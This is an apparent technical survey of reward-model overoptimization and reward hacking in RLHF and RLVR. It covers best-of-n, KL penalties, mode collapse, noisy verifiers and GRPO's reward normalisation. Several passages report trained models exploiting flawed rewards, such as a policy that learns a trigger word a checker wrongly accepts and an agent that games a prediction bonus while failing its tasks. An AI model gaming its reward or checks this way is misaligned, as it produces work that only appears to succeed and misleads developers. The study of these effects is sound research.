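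They also checked two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Scores for text written by a Llama chat model appeared to roughly follow a bell curve, while one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found little that a policy could exploit. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13 nats and raise its average score by only 0.03. These results are reassuring about these two models, but scores on ordinary text are weak evidence about the far larger range of text that a strong optimizer might reach.

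Capping the score would rule out enormous errors, but it can leave many responses nearly tied just below the cap. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses scores limited to the range from 0 to 1, where "heavy tail" means that many responses score close to the maximum, rather than that a few have extreme scores.

### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed error gives no protection when its size depends on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every true value, so the score is unbiased in the usual sense.

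In this example, responses that score 2 have an average true value of about 0.9, because many of them really are that good. Those that score 4 average only 0.3, because hardly any response deserves a 4 and nearly all that receive one are mediocre responses with a large error. As the threshold rises further, the average slowly rises back towards 1, the top of the noisy range, but never exceeds it. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that it approaches 0. If the reward model made the same errors on good responses as on mediocre ones, the average would keep growing, so making the score more accurate for the best responses makes strong selection worse.

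Something similar happens when answers are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few draws, the higher average wins. With many, the wider spread does, and the chance of selecting a right answer eventually falls to zero. The two maximums are about equal at

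n* ≈ exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. With standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, a lead of 2 in average score puts n* at about 3,000. Halving the lead brings it down to about 7. The formula is rough for such small numbers and ignores how common right answers are, but it shows how quickly the safe amount of selection shrinks as the average scores converge.

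Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, mostly in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers per pair. They scored the answers with six highly ranked reward models. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. In some settings accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while in others it levelled off or kept improving.

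*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, average true value under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. A developer who can measure true value on a sample of prompts can therefore look for a single best n.

### Overoptimization against a gold model

Gao and colleagues measured such a rise and fall in 2022. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and optimized an assistant against each one. Because the gold model could easily score any number of responses, they could track true value well past the point where a developer would normally stop.

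The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and would fall below its starting point past d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

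One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the averages. From ten candidates, best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it selected a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two scores to this kind of noise, but they attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length after longer answers stopped being better. In other experiments, Gao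 and colleagues saw optimized assistants give very long answers.

Kwa and colleagues use their theorems to reach a compatible explanation. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the errors in Gao's experiment depended on true value, perhaps because the features that earned undeserved reward also made responses worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues did not measure the shape of the error distribution, so their curves don't show which explanation is right.

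For near-ties, the explanation for the curve matters more than its shape. If ordinary noise were the only problem, a developer could let best-of-n choose among close candidates and waste only computing time. But if strong selection reaches responses that the reward model misjudges, the winner may not be close to the others in true value. The top two responses may have nearly equal reward scores and both be worse than the response that would have won with ten draws.

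### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how these curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. It comes from the simplified bell-curve model described earlier, with σ as the standard deviation of the true values. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that the average gain in true value is at most

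σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity inside the minimum. The first concerns the KL budget. A policy that selects independently of true value gains nothing on average, and a policy within K nats of it cannot shift much probability towards rare, excellent responses. Because the values are normally distributed, the gain is at most σ√(2K).

A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields an average value. Even a developer who knew the exact value of every response in the data could do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, whose expected value grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

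With 300,000 comparisons and p set at 0.001 for illustration, the second limit is 6.4 nats and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Ten times as much data would raise these limits to 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the bound, so it can't be lowered by more than that factor. Noisy labels leave the bound unchanged but make it harder to approach, especially when σ is small compared with the noise. Near-equal candidates therefore offer less to gain and require more data to gain it.

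The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow in step with log(pM), so doubling the data justifies only 0.69 more nats, whatever the size of the dataset. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence grows with log n, this means the number of draws can increase in proportion to the number of comparisons. The bound shows only that a larger budget cannot help; the reason to expect harm comes from experiments such as Gao's.

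Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of training data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also reweighted the same responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

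When the labels always matched the gold ranking, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. In a second set of runs, each label was drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry probability for that pair's gold scores. This flipped 33.6% of the labels, mostly on pairs with similar scores, but the curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

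The results clearly rule out gains proportional to M or its square root, but they are less decisive about the exact formula. Log M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6, so a curve based on log M looks much like one based on the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well with clean labels, and log M fits very slightly better with noisy ones. The experiments measured the highest gain at each amount of data, so they support the KL budget rule less directly than the gain formula.

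Both studies treat a gold model's score as true value, so they don't measure any mismatch between that score and what people want. In Gao and colleagues' riddle, for example, the winning answer from 30,000 draws was a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it had given the sponge, so by this measure going from ten draws to 30,000 improved the answer.

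A proxy may also share its gold model's mistakes, because both are language models trained in similar ways. If both overrate long answers, selecting longer answers raises the gold score and looks like success. Gao and colleagues warn that, because of correlations between reward models, their results could fail to carry over to human preferences. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

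A gold model almost never gives two different responses the same score, so these experiments count a lead of 0.01 as a real improvement even where people would see none. To test whether best-of-n chooses better responses among near-ties, researchers would need people to repeatedly judge the responses it selects, with the option to report no preference.

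## How can training turn a small reward gap into a near-certain choice?

The number of responses the developer can sample limits how strongly best-of-n can favour one of them. Reinforcement learning can favour a response much more strongly because each update builds on the previous ones. If training includes a KL penalty, one can calculate exactly what model an ideal run would produce, and the result depends on the reward gap divided by the KL coefficient β.

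### The exponential odds formula

The policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response, r(y) is its score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy π,

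average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The KL divergence from π* is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Dividing the formula for response A by the formula for response B cancels Z. With d as the reward gap between them,

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp(d/β)

A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, A's share of the two after ideal training is:

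| β | Gap of 0.02 (the kettle answers) | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In the first row, where β = 1, the assistant recommends vinegar as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts people will prefer that answer. At β = 0.01, training raises the same odds of 1.02 to the hundredth power, so the assistant recommends vinegar 88% of the time even though people barely prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this kind of distortion as a bias of the method itself and calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

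The same formula applies to noise in the reward model. If the kettle gap averaged 0.02 and had the same standard deviation as the gap in the earlier retraining experiment (0.22), a reward model one standard deviation above the average would lead the assistant to choose vinegar 92% of the time at β = 0.1. One standard deviation below the average, the figure would be 12%. Two developers using the same data and method could therefore end up with assistants that have opposite habits.

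### Collapse as the goal of training

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from this formula that a model can lose variety without any fault in the training algorithm. Mode collapse means that a model gives nearly all its probability to a few of many acceptable responses. When β is small, the optimal policy is itself collapsed, so a better algorithm would only reach it more reliably. GX-Chen and colleagues note that at a β of 0.001, the optimal policy effectively produces a single solution.

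The reference policy can offset a reward gap. If B starts out ten times as likely as A, the two end up equally likely when A's reward is higher by β × log 10. That is 0.23 at β = 0.1 but only 0.023 at β = 0.01, barely more than the kettle gap. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise find that variety depends mainly on β and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained model's, doesn't reliably preserve variety. Their paper also analyses the case of exactly equal rewards and proposes a remedy called MARA.

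*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It reasons that exp(r/β) is never zero, so every response the reference policy could give keeps some probability. The two results are mathematically compatible, because that probability can be tiny. With a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, B has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A user who asked the question a hundred times would have less than a 0.5% chance of ever seeing B, so to that user the policy has collapsed.

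In practice, the size of this effect depends on the β that developers choose. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, treats 0.04 as a strong penalty. On raw scores, even that would turn a gap of 0.1 into a 92% share. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), training with β = 0 is common when a program can check the answers. The formula then sets no finite limit on the odds, and how far they move depends on how long training lasts.

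### A small bias under two methods

The kettle formula concerns one pair of answers, but a bias affects many pairs in the same direction. A simple model shows what optimization does to such a bias. Suppose half of all responses have an irrelevant feature, such as a friendly opening line, that raises the score by 0.2. Scores otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions and are not experimental results.

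With best-of-n, a response that scores s is exp(0.2s − 0.02) times as likely to have the feature as to lack it, which is the ratio of the two bell curves at that score. The winner of 100 draws typically scores about 2.6, so it has the feature about 62% of the time. The winner of 1,000 draws typically scores about 3.4 and has the feature about 66% of the time.

Ideal reinforcement learning reweights responses by exp(s/β). If s follows a standard bell curve, this raises its mean by 1/β and produces a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats. At a KL divergence of K nats, 1/β is therefore about √(2K), and training multiplies the odds of the feature by about exp(0.2 × √(2K)).

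| KL divergence | Best-of-n | Exponential reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 nats | 62% (100 draws) | 63% |
| 5.9 nats | 66% (1,000 draws) | 67% |
| 10 nats | 70% (60,000 draws) | 71% |
| 50 nats | would need about 10²² draws | 88% |

The KL figures for best-of-n come from the usual formula. At equal pressure, best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour the feature almost equally, so in this model the amount of pressure matters far more than the method. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous here only because it can apply more pressure than anyone could by drawing more samples.

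At 50 nats, the average score has risen by about 10 standard deviations, and the feature accounts for less than 0.1 standard deviations of that rise. A developer watching the score would not notice the feature, even though users would see the same friendly opening in seven out of eight answers.

The 50-nat figure is not a forecast for a real model with that KL divergence. Few scores follow a bell curve ten standard deviations out, and a policy that changed only the feature could reach 88% with a KL divergence of just 0.33 nats.

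### Training without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a model gets there. In their simplified setting, the model chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and has one adjustable number for each. Training follows the exact gradient of average reward. They prove that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

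p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, here its reward minus the current average reward.

With only two outcomes and a reward gap of d, this rate is 2 × p_A × p_B × d. The better outcome, A, always gains probability, and the size of the gap affects only the speed. Starting from an even split, A reaches 90% after 6.6/d units of training time and 99% after 54/d. For the kettle gap of 0.02, those times are about 330 and 2,700. For a gap of 2, they are a hundred times shorter.

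The abstract by Sinha and colleagues describes faster growth, in which the log-ratio rises in proportion to the reward difference and the odds grow exponentially. Their theorem doesn't give that result for two outcomes. As A approaches certainty, its advantage shrinks towards zero and B is hardly ever sampled, so the odds eventually grow only in proportion to time.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also describes another common idealization, under which the odds do grow exponentially. Each step maximizes the average advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous step's model. This multiplies the odds by exp(ηd), where η is the step size. After t steps the factor is exp(ηdt), which equals the earlier formula with β = 1/(ηt), so training longer acts like lowering β. Because the penalty is measured from the previous step's model, it slows the drift but does not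 limit how far the model moves in total.

In Sinha's equation, an outcome's probability multiplies its own advantage, so a higher starting probability can temporarily outweigh a slightly lower reward. Suppose A scores 1.02, B scores 1.00 and a useless answer scores 0, with starting probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. A's term is 0.103 and B's is 0.149, so B's lead grows even though A scores higher. Once the useless answer has almost disappeared, the two-outcome formula applies and A slowly recovers. A run that stopped before then would favour the lower-scoring answer.

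With a KL penalty tied to a fixed reference policy, the odds stop moving once they have changed by a factor of exp(d/β). Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularization is therefore too strong if it is meant to include this penalty. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe such a penalty more accurately as a force that opposes collapse and needs careful tuning.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by how often the outcome appears. In the simplified setting, training then makes probabilities proportional to rewards, so the kettle answers, with scores of 1.34 and 1.32, would get 50.4% and 49.6%. But Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so subtracting 1.32 from both would leave the predicted preference between them unchanged while giving the vinegar answer 100%. The method makes sense only where a reward of zero means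 something real, such as "invalid".

Sinha and colleagues tested the scaled method on tasks of that kind. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, to propose hypotheses that fit some data, with a reward of 1 for each valid proposal. Ordinary training recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, and the scaled method recovered 44%. For three-dimensional structures, recovery rose from 32% to 90%. Because every valid proposal earned the same reward, these results provide little evidence about small gaps. On a molecule-design task with graded rewards, the scaled method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a high threshold, compared with 418 for a standard method.

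The correction depends on the same outcome appearing several times in a group of samples. If every answer is worded differently and counts as its own outcome, all the answers have the same measured frequency and the correction does nothing. Applying it to a chat assistant would require a way to decide which answers count as the same.

### When a checker is barely better than chance

A small gap can also separate right answers from wrong ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Rad and colleagues ask what happens when the checker makes random mistakes. They summarize its quality as

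J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

Youden's index, J, is the fraction of right answers a checker accepts minus the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is also the average reward gap between a right answer and a wrong one. A checker that accepts 51% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a J of 0.01.

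Rad and colleagues analysed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that draws several answers to each prompt and compares every reward with the group's average. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

−η × J × p² × (1 − p)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO divides by this spread, which changes the speed but not the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative, they take over, and if J is zero, p stays where it is on average. In this model a checker with a J of 0.01 and one with a J of −0.01 lead to opposite results, given enough time.

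Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise delays learning but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that halving J roughly doubles the training needed, but their formulas imply a longer delay late in training. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if the checker is perfect, but only in inverse proportion to time if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. If half the answers are wrong at the start, training with a checker that errs a quarter of the time in each direction (J = 0.5) would take about five times as long as with a perfect one to get wrong answers down to 1%, and more than forty times as long to reach 0.01%.

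A KL penalty removes the sharp threshold. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a single balance point, with fewer wrong answers than the reference policy if J is positive and more if J is negative. For raw rewards, the exponential formula shows that a stronger penalty, meaning a larger β, keeps a tiny J from having a large effect. If the reference policy is right half the time and J is 0.01, ideal training ends with 52.5% right answers at β = 0.1 and 73% at β = 0.01. If J is −0.01, the figures are 47.5% and 27%.

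To test the threshold, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly corrupted the test results. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of new problems.

| J | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
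| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory, and the drop from 13.4% to 0.2% is large for a change of 0.1 in J. But the theory doesn't explain why a J of −0.1 hurt so much more than a J of 0.3 helped. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering the effective J further. The results also don't show that noisy training would have caught up. All runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier ones were still behind.

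### Small signals in real training runs

A real run uses each prompt only a few times, so a tiny gap on one prompt is unlikely to have much effect. Suppose J is 0.01 and a group contains four right and four wrong answers, each accepted about half the time. The measured gap between them then has a standard deviation of 0.35, thirty-five times the true gap, so two such groups provide almost no information about it. But if the same gap exists on all of the roughly 10,000 prompts in Rad's experiment, two passes through the data give an average with a standard error of 0.0025, a quarter of the true gap. A consistent bias can therefore shape a model long before training has resolved any single near-tie.

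The evidence on random noise is mixed but mostly shows that models tolerate it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group. If reversals happen with probability q, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so it shrinks but keeps its sign as long as q is below one half. Average reward on 90 other problems stayed within one percentage point of clean training up to 20% reversals and was about two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

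When Plesner and colleagues reversed results for individual answers instead of whole groups, 10% noise lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about four points. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards and limits the size of each update (clipping), so two kinds of noise with the same average effect on reward can affect training differently.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. With a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, they also lower the final accuracy. Some models tolerate fewer errors than others. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress.

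J averages over all wrong answers, so it can hide a high reward for a few of them. For example, a checker might accept 90% of right answers, every wrong answer containing a certain phrase, and no other wrong answers. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, J is 0.89, which looks excellent. Yet wrong answers with the phrase earn 0.1 more on average than right answers do. If the reference policy is right half the time, the exponential formula at β = 0.01 raises the odds of a wrong answer with the phrase versus a right answer from 1 to 100 to about 220 to 1. Ideal training would end with more than 99% wrong answers.

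Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which something similar happened. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy on simple reasoning tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. A different trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect, because using it brought no more reward than answering correctly. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

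Experiments with wrong answer keys are harder to reconcile with the theory. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answer keys were all wrong. One version took its keys from the model's own mistakes, so the checker rejected every right answer and accepted some wrong ones. J was negative, yet the trained model solved more problems on its first attempt than it had before training. It ended up 8 to 10 points below a model trained on correct keys and did no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. Another version used random numbers as keys, which answers would seldom match. J was close to zero, so the theory predicts little change, but accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's.

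Rad's model assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but Zhu and Kang studied errors tied to particular questions. Rad's equation also describes the answers to a single training prompt, while learning from one prompt can change answers to others, for instance by teaching a format that helps everywhere. The sign of J is therefore a reasonable warning about a checker with random errors, but it can't predict the outcome of every run.

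Real models lose variety, as the idealized results suggest. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training with verifiable rewards often improves accuracy on the first attempt but lowers the chance of solving a problem in several attempts. In the *PrAg-PO* experiments, strengthening the penalty by raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave clearly lower accuracy than the method the paper proposes.

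It is less clear how much of this loss comes from the objective. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues that the loss doesn't depend on a particular algorithm, but cites other work that traces it to clipping, the model's structure or the course of training. To separate these explanations, one could train with a known β, measure the odds between pairs of responses before and after, and compare the change with the exponential formula's prediction, exp(d/β). A larger change than predicted would mean something other than the objective is also narrowing the model's choices.

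## Why does dividing by the spread of rewards magnify noise?

When training uses raw scores and a KL penalty, a small reward gap has little effect unless the penalty's coefficient, β, is also small. GRPO instead rescales scores by their spread within each group of responses, so a small gap affects training almost as much as a large one.

GRPO handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of n responses, often eight.
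2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

The result is the response's advantage, the number that tells the update how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose seven of eight responses score 0 and the eighth scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the eighth response is 0.875 above it. The standard deviation is 0.354, which gives the eighth response an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others −0.35. If the eighth response scores 0.001 instead, its lead and the standard deviation both shrink a thousandfold, and its advantage is still 2.47. (Some versions of GRPO compute the standard deviation by dividing by n instead of n − 1, which makes it 2.65.)

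In a group of two, the advantages are always 0.71 and −0.71 unless the scores tie. Dividing by the spread then keeps only the sign of the gap between the scores, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The two kettle answers, which scored 1.34 and 1.32, get the same advantages as a perfect answer paired with gibberish.

When all the rewards in a group are exactly equal, subtracting the mean leaves zero, so the group produces no reward update. Even the smallest gap makes the advantage jump from zero to full size. In practice, software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantage rises steeply with the gap instead of jumping. With a constant of 0.0001, the eighth response's advantage is 1.93 at a gap of 0.001 and 0.08 at a gap of 0.00001. Reward models rarely give two different responses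 scores as close as 0.00001, so nearly every group gets an update of about full size.

Dividing by the spread also weakens the protection a KL penalty gives to near-ties. By the exponential odds formula, training on raw scores with a β of 0.1 would leave the vinegar answer with a 55% share. With division and groups of eight, the average update would keep favouring vinegar until the probability of the citric acid answer fell below one in a billion, if these were the only two answers. The end point would be the same if the gap in scores were 2.

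### How much weight a noisy group gets

Dividing by the spread of rewards changes how much a group counts relative to other groups. It does not change the ratio of signal to noise within the group, because it scales both by the same factor.

Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on each of two prompts. The true values of the responses have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.02 on the second. True value then accounts for 96% of the variance in scores on the first prompt and 1% on the second. Without dividing by the spread, the second prompt's advantages would be about a fifth as large as the first's. Dividing makes them the same size, so a prompt whose responses barely differ in true value affects training as much as one whose responses differ clearly.

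Noise also affects which responses training encourages at all. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, estimate how often a noisy judge gives an advantage the right sign. For a response whose true value is one standard deviation from the group's average, the chance is

P(right sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/n))

SNR is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the judge's errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. In a group of eight, the sign is wrong 14% of the time when the two variances are equal and 22% of the time when the true variance is half the error variance. For the second prompt above, the formula gives 46%, which is close to chance.

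These calculations assume independent, normally distributed errors. Most responses lie closer to the average than the formula assumes, so their signs are wrong more often. Zheng and colleagues measured how inconsistent judges can be by rewriting travel plans for groups of people without changing any facts, then asking language models to score each version out of ten. In one case, discussing the three travellers in a different order changed Gemini 3 Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

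The sign depends on the subtraction, so wrong signs occur with or without the division. The division sets how hard the wrong push is.

### Small signals that took over training

The most controlled evidence comes from agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave the agent 10 points for success and 0 for failure. The agent also had to predict what it would observe next, and it gained or lost reward at each step as its predictions became more or less accurate. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per episode, a hundredth of the reward for success.

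When every attempt at a task failed, most of the remaining variation in reward came from the bonus, and the division scaled that variation up to a standard deviation of 1. Advantages reached 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division. They could exceed 2.47 because the software pooled up to 200 values from the individual steps of all the attempts. A single outlier among n values can have an advantage of (n − 1)/√n, which is about 14 when n is 200.

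| Prediction bonus | Division by the standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | No | 52.6% |

These figures are for a model with 4 billion parameters and have a standard error of about 3 points. The agent in the second row learned to predict its observations perfectly but completed almost nothing. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

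Success still ended at 1.0% with a bonus ten times smaller, because the bonus's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Removing the division after the collapse didn't help either, probably because the agent had no successes to learn from.

Wang also replaced the bonus with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, less than half the baseline, but the agent did not collapse. Magnified noise therefore did harm by itself, but the agent failed completely only when it could learn to exploit the signal. Many of the comparisons use a single run, although all eleven runs that Wang counts as sustaining both the bonus and the division collapsed, across three model sizes. A reward model's slight bias towards length could be exploited in the same way when answers are otherwise equal.

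Image generators show a similar pattern under less controlled conditions. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. The images in a group often looked alike, so their scores were close together, and dividing by the spread turned tiny gaps into large advantages, an effect the team calls "illusory advantage". When the reward model was UnifiedReward, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. Training with the HPSv2 reward model made the images badly oversaturated after about 160 steps.

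HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than the other reward model's, which fits the explanation, but the two models could also have different biases. Training on HPSv2 lowered the generator's score for following prompts from 61.3 to 58.8, but raised its scores on three quality measures that were not used in training. The evidence for oversaturation is mainly the images.

### What happens without the division

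In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model without dividing by the spread of rewards. They argue that dividing helps when scores are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model.

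| Measure | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers per prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved quality but restored little of the variety of the untrained model, which averaged 5.28 distinct answers. It increased variety more when training also rewarded responses for differing in meaning from the rest of their group, raising the average from 3.35 to 5.49. On math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

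The experiment supports the argument but does not isolate noise as the cause. Li and colleagues did not vary how noisy the reward model was. Removing the division also changes the average size of the updates, so part of the gain may come from what is effectively a different learning rate.

### Why developers divide at all

A small reward gap can reflect a real difference between responses, and without rescaling, a model may take a very long time to learn from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a reward model barely separates a policy's responses, the objective is nearly flat and the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. A less accurate reward model that separates them more widely can train a better policy in the same amount of time.

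In the simplified model of training without a penalty, the vinegar answer in the kettle example needed about 330 units of time to reach 90%. Dividing by the exact standard deviation would cut that to 2.7, the same as for a gap of 2. The model would learn to favor the vinegar answer more than a hundred times faster, whether the small gap reflected a real difference in quality or an error.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the division can do less harm, because a group with both right and wrong answers can't have a tiny spread. For k right answers out of n, the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n. In a mixed group of eight, the largest possible standard deviation is only about 1.5 times the smallest.

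Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of a GRPO update on such rewards is proportional to this standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, the update size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. In large groups, GRPO therefore gives a problem that the model solves 5% of the time 44% as much weight as one it solves half the time, while Dr. GRPO gives it only 19% as much. In a simulated training run on 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

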